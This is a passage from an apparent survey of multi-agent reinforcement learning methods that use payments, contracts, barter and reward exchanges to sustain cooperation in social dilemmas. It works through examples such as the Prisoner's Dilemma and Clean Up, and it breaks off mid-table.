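Pairs of LIO agents came close to the optimum of 9 in the Escape Room, and groups of three, which need two agents at the lever, came close to their optimum of 8. Agents with an extra giving action had uneven results, as the previous section described. Yang and colleagues also added a giving action to agents that used opponent shaping, which anticipates how one's own actions will change what the other agent learns, but these agents too succeeded only in some runs.

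The two LIO agents started with the same design and the same options, and worked out during training which of them would pull the lever. The agent that ended up at the lever received payments for pulling it and almost nothing for its other actions. The agent that ended up at the door received almost nothing, as we would expect from the gradient, because the agent at the lever had nothing to gain by paying it.

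### A harvester that pays a cleaner

Yang and colleagues then trained pairs of agents in small versions of Clean Up, on 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 maps with 50-step episodes. They removed the tagging beam and fixed the direction agents face, so an agent has to walk to the river to clean it and cannot fire at the waste from among the apples. This makes the dilemma harsher, but the setting is otherwise easier than the five-agent game because each agent sees the whole map and has only one possible partner to pay.

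On both maps, LIO agents collected far more apples than ordinary learners, learners that could give rewards, or agents with a built-in aversion to inequality. Their score approached that of a system trained centrally to maximise the pair's joint reward. One agent came to specialise in cleaning, while the other picked nearly all the apples. By the end of training, only the harvester was giving rewards to the other agent. Videos on the project's web page, *Learning to Incentive Other Learning Agents*, show that the inequity-averse agents cooperated to some extent but did not fully specialise.

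Yang and colleagues tested whether the harvester was paying its partner for cleaning or merely for being at the river. They took harvesters saved at several points in training and placed them with three scripted partners. One moved in the river without cleaning, one cleaned successfully, and one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. They averaged the payments over 20 episodes for each test. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes of training, the harvester paid significantly more for successful cleaning than for missing.

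This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because the harvester's network had to learn which cleaning beams removed waste. In Clean Up, the designers gave the incentive function a signal for each agent that had fired its beam, which pointed it towards the relevant kind of action. But the signal was the same whether or not the beam hit waste, so the network had to learn the difference from the picture of the map, where waste disappeared only after a hit.

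After 40,000 episodes, however, the harvester also paid the partner that missed. Yang and colleagues think its real partner had become so reliable that the network no longer received examples of misses and "forgot" that they were worthless. In the Escape Room, where agents kept taking random actions at least twice as often as in Clean Up, the payments stayed accurate. But random actions also carry a risk. Around episode 30,000 on the smaller map, a cleaner that had worked consistently stopped for a while, which Yang and colleagues attribute to payments for the wrong actions.

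If the payments are accurate only while both agents keep exploring and learning, they may fail once training ends. Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025), in *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, tested this in Clean Up by freezing the incentive functions and making the agents explore again. They found that LIO did not reliably produce payments that kept the system stable. Its performance also depended on the agents' starting positions and on whether the designers had built helpful assumptions into the incentive function.

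### A norm or a bilateral arrangement?

The arrangement between the cleaner and the harvester is better described as bilateral than as a norm. It resembles a norm in that the harvester's payments respond to what the cleaner does. But a norm is something the members of a group expect of one another, and here there is no third agent to respond if the harvester stops paying.

Yang and colleagues observed that the payer in the Escape Room did not always pay, and suggest that it may have learned to skip the payment when its partner was already likely enough to pull the lever. The gradient shows how this could happen. A payment is worthwhile to a LIO agent only if it changes what the receiver learns to do. Once the receiver nearly always pulls the lever, another payment can hardly make it pull more, so the first factor in the gradient shrinks towards zero while the cost remains. The agent then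 has little reason to keep paying, even though a bargain would oblige it to pay for each pull.

In larger groups, agents can also free-ride on each other's payments. Suppose that B cleans while A and C pick apples. If A pays B, C benefits just as much and pays nothing, so A would prefer that C paid. Dong and colleagues call this a second-order social dilemma. It repeats the original problem, with payments in place of cleaning. It cannot arise between one cleaner and one harvester, because only the harvester could pay.

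Dong and colleagues studied the problem in a one-step game with ten agents, using penalties instead of payments. Agents can contribute to a public good, benefit from it without contributing, or stay out. Some contributors also punish non-contributors, and lose 0.35 for each one they punish. A contributor that leaves the punishing to others avoids this loss, so it always does better. Learning therefore eliminates the punishers, then the contributors, and cooperation collapses from every starting point.

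The same study found signs of this in Clean Up. LIO learned to cooperate within two million steps in groups of three agents but was less effective in larger groups, and agents trained with Dong and colleagues' own payment method alternated between cooperation and collapse. This seems at odds with the original experiments, in which LIO reached the optimum in an Escape Room with five agents, three of them at the lever. Yang and colleagues took that as evidence that the method scales well, since each additional receiver adds only one more product to the gradient. But that reason concerns computation and doesn't address the second-order dilemma of who is willing to pay. The Escape Room may also be too easy a test, with only three positions and episodes of at most five steps.

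Dong and colleagues' remedy is homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with one another. They added a term to training that encourages agents that behave similarly in the game to pay and punish others in similar ways. This pushes a harvester that doesn't pay the cleaners to copy the harvesters that do. With five agents in Clean Up, three came to pick apples while two cleaned, all the payments went from the harvesters to the cleaners, and cooperation stayed stable. Without the extra term, the method did worse than every alternative they tested, with both five and ten agents.

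This comes closer to a norm, because the harvesters share a pattern of paying and none of them free-rides on the others. But the researchers built in the pressure to conform and chose which behaviour counts as similar, while the agents learned which pattern to conform to.

In 2026, Altmann and colleagues retested LIO with 20 runs per setting. LIO agents again cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not when the researchers rescaled the rewards. They did less well in Coin, where an agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is in that other agent's colour. Pairs of LIO agents left each other's coins alone less often than pairs trained with three of the rival methods. In Coin with four agents and Harvest with twelve, two of these three methods, both based on exchanges between neighbouring agents, produced the most cooperation.

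### One payer for the whole group

Several later methods avoid the second-order dilemma by having only one party give incentives. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps LIO's look-ahead but has a central designer learn one incentive function for all the agents. The method also needs less data, because it reuses the second episode of each round as the first episode of the next.

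*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removed the need to know how the receivers learn. It uses records of the agents' play to estimate two values for every action, one for the agent's own reward (payments included) and one for the group's total reward. It then adjusts the payments until the action that is best for the group is also best for the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating then earns an agent more reward than defecting, whatever its partner does. Any competent learner should therefore cooperate, so the mechanism does not have to predict how each agent will update its policy. IQ-Flow outperformed the 2021 design in the Escape Room and in two-player Clean Up.

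These methods lack the self-interested payments that made LIO interesting as an account of how compensation might emerge. The central designer works for the group's welfare because its makers gave it that goal, and its payments do not come out of any agent's earnings. The method in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) is even further from compensation. It involves no payments, and the agents' rewards come from a function fitted to examples of groups that withstood disruption.

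A single payer makes the mathematics easier. Yang and colleagues proved convergence only for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and left open how to analyse a system in which everyone's payments keep changing everyone else's incentives. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) gives a partial answer for one leader that pays several followers. Its algorithm searches for payments and follower policies together, requiring each follower to do as well as it can given its payments, instead of looking one update ahead. Wei, Han and Fu prove that the search converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the leader's result, although a better solution may exist.

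The proof depends on strong assumptions. The leader knows each follower's decision problem, and a follower with several equally good policies adopts the one the leader prefers. Most importantly, no follower's actions affect another follower. In Clean Up, how much an agent gains by cleaning depends on whether the others clean, so the result doesn't cover the kind of game LIO was designed for.

A central payer can also learn what to pay before the agents start to play. Guresti and colleagues first trained an IQ-Flow mechanism, then let agents learn under it in two-player Clean Up. These agents did significantly better than agents that shared a common reward.

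## Payment rules and contracts fixed before play

LIO agents adjust their payments as they learn, but they look only one update ahead and bear almost none of the cost. Payments can instead be fixed before learning starts. Whoever sets them can then compare costs and benefits over the whole of play, and an agent that owes a payment cannot withhold it once the other has done the work.

### Owners who set the payments

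In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) model learning agents that act for owners, such as firms whose software bids in online auctions. Each owner first chooses a *payment policy*, a table that lists how much its agent will pay each of the others for every combination of actions the agents might take in a round. Payments can't be negative or exceed a large cap. The agents then play the game repeatedly and learn from their rewards after payments. No outside money enters, so every payment comes out of the payer's earnings. Each owner wants its agent to earn the highest long-run average reward after payments.

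The agents may use any no-regret algorithm. A learner has no regret if its long-run average payoff is at least that of the best single action it could have repeated throughout. In complicated games, this property doesn't determine what the learner will do. But if one action is better than the rest whatever the other agents do, a no-regret learner eventually takes it almost all the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that action is defection, so without payments both agents get −2.

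Suppose A's owner promises B 1.1 for every round in which B cooperates. The payoffs, with A's first, become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −2.1, 0.1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | −1.1, −1.9 | −2, −2 |

B now does better by 0.1 if it cooperates, whatever A does, while A still does better by 1 if it defects. The learners therefore settle on A defecting and B cooperating, for a total of −3. Any payment above 1 more than makes up for what B loses by cooperating, so A's owner will pay barely more than 1, which leaves A near −1 and B near −2.

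Unlike a LIO agent, A's owner can pay the full price and still gain, because it compares a steady cost of about 1 per round with a steady benefit of 2.

However, B's owner can do better by promising A 1.1 for cooperating. Both agents then cooperate, the payments cancel, and B gets −1 instead of −1.9. In the equilibrium that Kolumbus and colleagues describe, A's owner prevents this by also promising B the maximum payment whenever A cooperates. To get A to cooperate, B's owner would have to promise A more than the maximum, so it can do almost no better than to pay nothing. This extra promise costs A's owner nothing in the long run, because A learns never to cooperate. There is also an equilibrium with the roles reversed, in which B's owner pays.

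With these payoffs the block seems pointless, since it lowers B's payoff by about 0.9 and doesn't raise A's. If both owners promise 1.1 for the other agent's cooperation, each gets −1, and neither can gain more than 0.1 by switching to any other policy. Mutual promises are therefore an equilibrium in the same approximate sense, with the best possible total of −2, although Kolumbus and colleagues list only the two lopsided equilibria. Mutual promises would stop being an equilibrium if the temptation to defect were stronger. For example, if defecting against a cooperator gained an agent 1.5 while defecting against a defector still gained 1, each owner would rather pay the other agent to cooperate and let its own defect.

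### When an owner gains by paying

The same reasoning gives a test for whether an owner can profit by steering the agents to a given outcome. After payments, each of the other agents must get at least as much as its best reply to that outcome would earn, or it will learn to do something else. The owner keeps what is left of the total. So steering is profitable if

(total reward at the outcome) − (sum of the other agents' best-reply payoffs) > (what the owner gets now).

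Under mutual cooperation, the total payoff is −2, but B could get 0 by defecting. A's owner would have to pay B enough to match that, which leaves the owner with −2, the same as it already gets. If only B cooperates, the total is −3, but B would get only −2 by defecting too, so A's owner keeps −1. A single paying owner therefore improves the total but stops halfway to mutual cooperation, because persuading B takes the same payment in both cases and the owner would lose 1 more by having its own agent cooperate.

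Steering requires much smaller payments when the best outcome is already a Nash equilibrium that the learners have failed to reach. The Stag Hunt is such a game. Hunting together gives each agent 2, foraging gives 1, and hunting alone gives −6 in the medium-risk version. Suppose A's owner promises to pay B 8 whenever A forages. Foraging now gives A −7 or worse, so A does better by hunting, even alone. B then learns to hunt too, because its partner always hunts. Once both have learned, A's owner pays nothing and receives 2 instead of 1.

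Kolumbus and colleagues prove in general that if the outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium and the agents are not already playing it, some owner gains by paying to make it the only long-run outcome. The cost per round shrinks towards zero, since the owner pays only while the agents are still making mistakes. If the outcome with the highest total payoff is not an equilibrium, the same holds for any owner who passes the test above.

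They call a game *stable* if paying nothing is an equilibrium among the owners whatever no-regret algorithms the agents use. Many games are unstable. A finite game is unstable if no-regret learners could settle on play with a lower total payoff than the best Nash equilibrium without randomisation. The Stag Hunt is unstable because learners can settle on foraging. This theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no better equilibrium to move to, but that game is also unstable whenever one agent's cooperation raises the other's payoff by more than it lowers its own. Here, cooperating raises the other agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the cooperator's by 1.

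Another theorem covers two-player games in which the learners have only one possible long-run outcome. Such a game is unstable, whichever no-regret agents play it, if the payoffs when one player commits first to an action differ from the payoffs when the other does. An owner can commit its agent to an action by promising to make a large payment whenever the agent plays any other action.

With two players, each owner does at least as well in every equilibrium of the payment game as it would have done if neither paid. An owner who was doing worse could restore the original game by returning whatever the other agent paid and cancelling its own payments. The improvement is *weak*, meaning that one owner may take nearly all of the gain, as A's owner does above. The argument fails with three or more players because an owner can't cancel a payment between two others that works against it.

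### How much welfare the owners lose

Kolumbus and colleagues compare totals as ratios, using a scale on which a cooperator whose partner defects gets 0 and each agent gets 1 if both defect. Adding 3 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above converts it to this scale. The total payoff is then 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for the lopsided equilibrium and 2 for mutual defection.

In any symmetric game of this form, the best possible total is less than twice the total in either of the lopsided equilibria. Without payments, there is no such limit. For example, if mutual cooperation gave each agent 100 and exploiting a cooperator gave 101, learners would end with a total of 2 out of a possible 200 without payments and 101 with them.

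The bound fails if the players differ enough. Suppose A would get 100 by exploiting B, and B would get only 3 by exploiting A. In one equilibrium A's owner pays and the total is 100, and in another B's owner pays and the total is 3. The loss in the worse equilibrium grows without limit as the gap between the players widens.

It matters a good deal which equilibrium the owners reach, but the theory doesn't determine this. It assumes that owners know the whole game and leave their policies unchanged long enough for the agents to finish learning. Kolumbus and colleagues suggest adding a second layer of learning over the policies, but they do not pursue it. Trading bots on blockchain markets already offer payments that depend on what others do, to get their transactions executed first. A higher total payoff for the agents may come at someone else's expense, as when bidders in an auction pay one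 another to keep the price down.

### Why voluntary promises can miss the best outcome

Economists studied side payments earlier, but with rational players rather than learners. If an action harms others more than it benefits the person who takes it, those others can offer that person a sum between the two amounts to stop. But Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005) showed that in some games, every equilibrium with side payments is inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. In their model, players simultaneously make binding promises, of any size, to pay one another depending on the outcome, and then play the game once.

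*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) explains the problem using a version of Chicken, in which two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | 2 swerves | 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. But driver 1 can promise to pay driver 2 20 if that happens. If driver 1 then swerved and driver 2 went straight, driver 1 would get −19, which is worse than a crash. Driver 1 will therefore go straight whatever driver 2 does, so driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 never pays the 20 and gets 2 instead of 1, while the total falls to 2.

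The same device got both agents hunting in the Stag Hunt. A player who promises to pay if its own agent takes some action rules that action out, which can help or hurt the group. Driver 2 could cancel the promise by promising 20 in return, but the drivers make their promises at the same moment, and each would like to be the one who has committed. Geffner and colleagues describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma in the promises, because each player uses the power to commit for private advantage and the group can lose.

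Their other example concerns the size of the payment. Two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, each gets 0, and if they choose differently, each gets −2. If both choose Y, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. A transfer of 6 from player 1 to player 2 would change that last outcome to 4 and 3, which both prefer to 0. But with a transfer of only 1, player 2 does as well choosing Y as X when player 1 chooses Y, getting −2 either way. Player 1 has no reason to promise more, and player 2 would end up worse off than if nobody had promised anything.

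### Small steps, vetoes and hierarchies

Geffner and colleagues respond by changing how players make their promises. Players build up their promises over many stages, and a cap limits how much each player can add per stage. After every stage, the players vote on whether to continue. If anyone objects, the promising stops and the game starts with the promises made so far.

With a cap of 1, player 1 adds 1 to the transfer in each of six stages, and then both choose Y. Both keep to this plan because they can always stop and choose X, which gives each of them 0. That threat holds at every stage because a player who departs from X alone loses 2, so a new promise worth at most 1 can't make X a bad choice. Without the cap, a player could remove the threat with a single promise.

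They prove that, for almost any Nash equilibrium of a finite game, if a division of the highest possible total leaves every player strictly better off than in that equilibrium, then some equilibrium of the staged procedure produces that division. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both agents could get −1, or one could get −0.5 and the other −1.5.

The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but players still have to find one. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that the constructions may be too complex for agents to discover on their own, and that players who agree on the total may disagree about how to divide it. They suggest a default such as an equal split of the gain. The proof covers players who can reason through every stage in advance, not learning agents.

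A simpler remedy is a veto. Players make all their promises, then vote, and if anyone objects, all the promises are void. This achieves much the same outcomes as the staged procedure. Geffner and colleagues think a veto is usually unrealistic, because it lets players cancel binding contracts that others have made.

Some institutions do have a veto, however. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) considers groups that choose by consensus. A proposal passes only if everyone ranks it first, and otherwise a default stands. Before voting, members can promise one another payments that depend on which alternative wins. In Kavner's example, total welfare is 17 under the first option and 13 under the second, which is the default.

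| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| First option | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| First option after transfers | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Agent 5 pays a total of 4 to those who would lose by the change, so everybody can now vote for it. Kavner proves that under consensus such an agreement always exists, that it always picks the alternative with the highest total, and that a simple algorithm finds it quickly. The agreement is stable against both individuals and groups, so no set of members can make a new deal that leaves some of them better off and none worse off. Under other voting rules, a stable agreement may not exist, but any that does must still pick the alternative with the highest total. Kavner assumes throughout that members keep their promises.

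Payments also reach the highest total reward more easily when influence runs in one direction. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) studies learners arranged in a tree, like managers and their staff. Each agent's reward depends on its own action and on those of the agents directly below it. In every round, each agent recommends an action to each agent directly below it and offers a payment for taking that action. The smallest payment that works equals what the receiver gives up by complying, so it compensates the receiver exactly.

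The top agent's payment must cover the losses of every agent below it. Suppose a middle agent loses 1 by doing a job with help from the agent below, and that agent loses 2 by helping. The top agent must offer the middle agent just over 3, and the middle agent passes on 2 of that to the agent below. The top agent will do this only if the job is worth more than 3 to it, which is also when the job benefits the group.

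Scheid and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm brings the average total reward ever closer to the best possible. The agents at the bottom of the hierarchy learn first, and each one above waits until those below respond reliably. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't fit this structure because each agent's reward depends on the other's action, so neither can be placed below the other.

The proof assumes that agents can see what those directly below them do and that nobody manipulates the learning process. For instance, an agent might refuse a low offer for a while to make the agent above think a higher wage is necessary. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the approach of learning prices first and then steering to one payer and one agent in a world that changes with the agent's actions.

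### Contracts that every agent must accept

*Get It in Writing*, by Christoffersen and colleagues, gives reinforcement learners a veto of the kind Geffner and colleagues describe, but only one agent makes an offer. The researchers add a negotiating stage to the start of a game:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which is a rule that moves reward between agents depending on what happens in the game.
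2. Each of the other agents accepts or refuses.
3. If all accept, the contract applies automatically throughout the game. If any agent refuses, they play the original game.

The transfers are zero-sum. A contract doesn't forbid any action, either. An agent can still defect, but it then pays the agreed price.

The example contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with exactly the payoffs used here, fines a defector 1.5 and gives the money to the other agent.

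| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| A defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If both defect, the fines cancel. Each agent now does better by 0.5 if it cooperates, whatever the other does, so both cooperate and the total is −2. Any fine above 1 would make both agents cooperate. A payment policy lets an owner reward the other agent, whereas a contract can change both agents' incentives at once, so neither has to choose between paying and working.

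Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when contracts are added to a very wide class of games, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises collective welfare. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if each agent's strategy would still be its best choice from any point the game might reach, which excludes empty threats. The proof requires that the agents can observe the full state of the game and that the range of possible contracts is rich enough.

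The proposer works backwards from what the others will accept. An agent accepts a contract if it expects to do at least as well as it would in the original game, so the proposer leaves each of the others exactly that much and keeps the rest of the total. Because the contract doesn't change what the others require, a self-interested proposer makes the total as large as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could combine the fine with a flat charge of 0.9 that B pays in every round. B would accept, because it would end on −1.9 instead of the −2 it would get by refusing, and A would end on −0.1.

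The guarantee depends on having a single proposer, and the theorem assumes that proposer has already been chosen. Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample in which several agents can propose contracts and the outcome is no longer optimal. This fits Jackson and Wilkie's result, since rival proposers can again use their offers against one another.

### Experiments with contracts

The theorem applies to agents that can foresee how everyone will behave under every contract, but learning agents have to find this out by trial and error. An agent that proposes a good contract before the others have learned to play under it will see little benefit and may give up on it. Contracts also give agents more to learn, because the best behaviour in the game depends on which contract is in force.

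Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs each, in five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. The researchers designed the contracts for each game by hand, and the agents chose terms from a fixed range. Groups with contracts achieved higher collective welfare than agents that learned separately without them.

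Gifting failed in the same study's Prisoner's Dilemma, although gifts and contracts both move reward between the same agents after the same actions. The contract seems to have worked because the agents committed to the transfer beforehand.

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, extended the theory to agents that see only part of the game. Full optimality is then no longer certain, but a wider range of contracts still leads to higher welfare. A wider range is also harder to explore, so the designer has to balance welfare against ease of exploration. To make exploration easier, Haupt and colleagues used a training method adapted from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to pursue several goals.

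Eight agents is a small group, and unanimous consent probably becomes harder to learn as groups grow, because agents sometimes refuse contracts at random while exploring. If each of seven responders accepts 90% of the time, a contract that would benefit them all takes effect in only 48% of attempts. In the 2024 thesis *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, Christoffersen lists larger groups as future work.

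### What enforcement assumes

In these experiments, an agent can defect and pay the fine, but it can't withhold the fine, dispute whether it defected, or leave the contract halfway through. The training program changes the agents' rewards directly. Christoffersen describes this as software infrastructure that lets agents commit in advance to changing their own objectives.

For agents that belong to different firms, this would require an enforcer that can observe the conduct named in the contract, which is easy for a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma and much harder for careless driving. The enforcer would also need control over money or some other resource, and the agents would have to treat that resource as reward. An agent trained only to arrive on time, for example, has no reason to change its driving when its owner's account loses money, unless the owner builds the loss into its training.

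The payment policies of Kolumbus and colleagues need less agreement, because an owner can promise a payment without asking anyone, but they depend just as much on enforcement. If A's owner could switch the policy off after B had learned to cooperate, A would save its 1.1 per round until B learned to defect again. B's only protection is that the policy stays fixed. These mechanisms therefore solve the problem of underpaid work by assuming that promised payments will be made. That assumption is reasonable, and people rely on courts and banks to enforce payment too, but the agents themselves have not learned to keep their promises.

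### Is an agreed contract a norm?

Each agent learns, for its own reward, which terms to propose, whether to accept them, and how to act once they apply. The researchers supply the negotiating stage, the form of the contract and its enforcement. Cooperation under a contract is therefore emergent in a limited sense, much as trade is when a government has already provided property law.

It is harder to call the cooperation itself a norm. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it. Under the 1.5 fine, an agent does better by cooperating even if it is certain that its partner will defect. If a researcher replaced the partner with one that always defects, a well-trained agent would keep cooperating and collect the fines. The condition "I will if you will" applies only when the agents accept or refuse the contract, because one refusal releases everybody.

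When an agent defects, the contract moves the reward, so the others do not need to respond to uphold the pattern. No agent can therefore free-ride by leaving punishment to the rest, which is how cooperation collapsed in Dong and colleagues' public goods game. But the agents also get no practice in responding to defectors. Once the contract ends, the original incentives return, and independent learners would likely drift back to defection.

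A contract is closer to a law or a treaty than to a norm, but norms might still develop around contracts. If agents in a large population met many different partners, they might come to expect similar terms from all of them and reject proposers who demanded more than the usual share. An agent that refused would then be responding to a breach of shared expectations, and would lower its own payoff by doing so. This cannot happen in the standard theory, where a responder accepts any offer at least as good as no contract.

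## Two-way exchange: barter, tokens and reported reward differences

A contract commits agents to payments before play begins. Agents can also exchange things during play, with each making a transfer in return for the other's, but the agent that gives first may get nothing back.

### What barter needed

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could produce, trade and eat fruit. Ten agents share a map for 1,000 steps. Half are Apple Farmers, who pick apples easily and bananas with difficulty but get a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for an apple. The other half, the Banana Farmers, have the opposite skills and tastes.

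Handing over fruit in this world is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An Apple Farmer that gives away an apple loses 1, and its partner gains 8. If two farmers each give one fruit, both get 8 instead of 1. But an agent that receives without giving gets 9, and one that gives without receiving gets 0. When agents could trade only by dropping fruit or handing it to the nearest agent, they tried these actions briefly and then stopped.

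Trade emerged once the environment no longer let agents take without giving. Each agent could advertise one of 18 offers, such as one apple for two bananas. When two agents within four squares of each other made compatible offers, the environment swapped the fruit in a single step. It matched the most generous offers first, which gave agents a reason to try new prices.

Even then, trade depended on a hunger penalty of 1 per step, which began once an agent had gone 30 steps without eating. Agents soon learned to avoid the penalty almost entirely, but when Johanson and colleagues removed it, virtually no trade developed. Without it, agents mostly picked the fruit they liked and ate it at once, so they had nothing to offer. The penalty led them to also gather the fruit that was easier to pick and carry some spare.

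The agents arrived at the prices themselves. With equal numbers of apple and banana trees, they settled on one apple per banana. With twice as many apple trees, they settled on three apples for two bananas. Both sides would have done better at any price on offer than by eating their own produce, so the price did not have to follow scarcity. The price of apples did not rise when apples were made more rewarding for Banana Farmers alone, although an economist would expect it to.

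The trading rules also affected who gained. Johanson and colleagues added an action that accepts the best offer nearby. In all 14 settings they tested, one type of farmer ended up making every offer and the other accepting them, and the price moved in favour of the type making offers. The accepting type got worse terms because it had quickly learned to accept offers, which is easier than learning to make them.

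### Tokens of thanks

Barter requires goods that agents value differently. Phan and colleagues designed a protocol called Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in which agents exchange reward itself. After every step of the game, the agents do the following:

1. **Request.** An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends a token worth x to each of its neighbours, which are the agents it can communicate with.
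2. **Response.** Each receiver checks whether its own reward plus the token meets its expectations. If so, it replies with +x. If not, it replies with −x.
3. **Adjustment.** Each agent adds the largest token and the lowest reply it received to its own reward, and learns from the total.

To judge whether it is doing as well as expected, an agent adds its latest reward to the discounted value it predicts for the future, then subtracts the value it had predicted one step earlier. A result of zero or more counts as doing well. Including future value matters, because a simpler version that compared the latest reward with the average so far ended in mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

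In a general Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector receives T, mutual cooperators each receive R, mutual defectors each receive P, and a lone cooperator receives S, with T > R > P > S. Altmann and colleagues give the payoffs under MATE as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | R + 2x, R + 2x | S + x, T − x |
| A defects | T − x, S + x | P, P |

If both agents cooperate, each receives a token and a positive reply. If only one defects, the defector does well enough to send a token, but the token does not make up for the cooperator's loss, so the cooperator replies with −x. If both defect, neither does well enough to send a token.

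Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if R + 2x ≥ T − x, which means x ≥ (T − R)/3. Cooperating with a defector is at least as good if S + x ≥ P, which means x ≥ P − S. The token must therefore be at least the larger of these two values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, so P − S = 1, (T − R)/3 = 1/3, and the smallest sufficient token is 1.

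| MATE with x = 1 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| A defects | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

With a token of exactly 1, A gains 2 by cooperating when B cooperates and is indifferent when B defects. Any larger token makes cooperation strictly better in both cases. The table depends on agents being dissatisfied when both defect. An agent that has grown used to −2 is not disappointed by another −2, so the table is probably less accurate for a pair that has settled into defection than for learners whose behaviour is still mixed.

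Sending a token does not reduce the sender's reward. When both agents cooperate, their adjusted rewards total 2, although their rewards from the game total −2. The protocol therefore adds reward that no agent earned in the game, so tokens are not zero-sum transfers.

With a token of 1, MATE agents matched LIO in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and did better than all other methods tested in the coin-collecting game Coin. In Harvest with twelve agents, MATE kept its high returns, while the returns of LIO, gifting and independent learning eventually declined.

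The results were sensitive to the size of the token. Phan and colleagues tried five values from 0.25 to 4 in Coin with four agents, and only a token of 1 led to higher welfare than random play. With larger tokens, one agent often "bribed" the rest to move away and collected the coins alone. In Harvest, with a token of 4, neighbouring agents gained more by rewarding each other with tokens for doing nothing than by picking apples, while agents with nobody in sight picked apples greedily. *MEDIATE* (2024), a follow-up, calls the preset token a central limitation of MATE and aims to remove it.

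### Answering with the difference

Altmann and colleagues' method, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), has no token to set. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected, as defined above, reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that figure from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

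Suppose A defects while B cooperates. A gets 0 and reports it. B gets −3 and reports nothing because it is doing badly. If B's average is also −3, its answer to A is −3 − 0 = −3. A adds this to its payoff and ends with −3, while B subtracts it and ends with −3 + 3 = 0, so the two have swapped payoffs. If both agents do the same thing, the difference is zero once their averages have settled, and their payoffs stay the same.

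| DRIVE | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| A defects | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

A now gains 2 by cooperating, whatever B does. Cooperating is better for A in every Prisoner's Dilemma under this exchange, because R is always larger than S and T is always larger than P. The transfer of 3 is well above the 1 needed to compensate B for its cost. It also exceeds the 2 that A gained from B's cooperation, so A would have been better off under mutual defection.

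The full swap occurs only after B has been exploited for some time. In a two-agent game, a defector that reports its reward ends up with exactly its partner's average reward. If B has usually been getting −1, A gets −1 from a single defection, no worse than if it had cooperated. The penalty comes later, as B's average falls and A's rises. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that agents respond to systematic exploitation rather than one unlucky step.

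In larger groups, each agent counts only the lowest difference it receives and the lowest it sends, so one badly exploited neighbour is enough to cancel a defector's gain, even if the others are content. Altmann and colleagues prove that cooperation is also dominant in a network of Prisoner's Dilemmas, but their proof assumes that each pair settles its differences separately. It does not cover the version they tested in groups, which combines several neighbours' answers. That version also isn't zero-sum. If a defector with a reward of 0 exploits two cooperators with rewards of −3 each, the defector loses only 3, while each cooperator gains 3.

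### When the scale of rewards changes

Multiplying every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by ten doesn't change the dilemma. Altmann and colleagues used this to test how far incentive methods depend on numbers chosen for one game. They trained each method 20 times in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coin with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. They then repeated the training without retuning the methods, while all the agents' rewards grew steadily, shrank towards zero, started at ten times the usual size and rose in steps, or swung up and down.

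| Method | Rewards unchanged | Rewards changing |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | Joint best with MATE in Coin and Harvest | Little affected, apart from brief dips as the swinging rewards neared zero |
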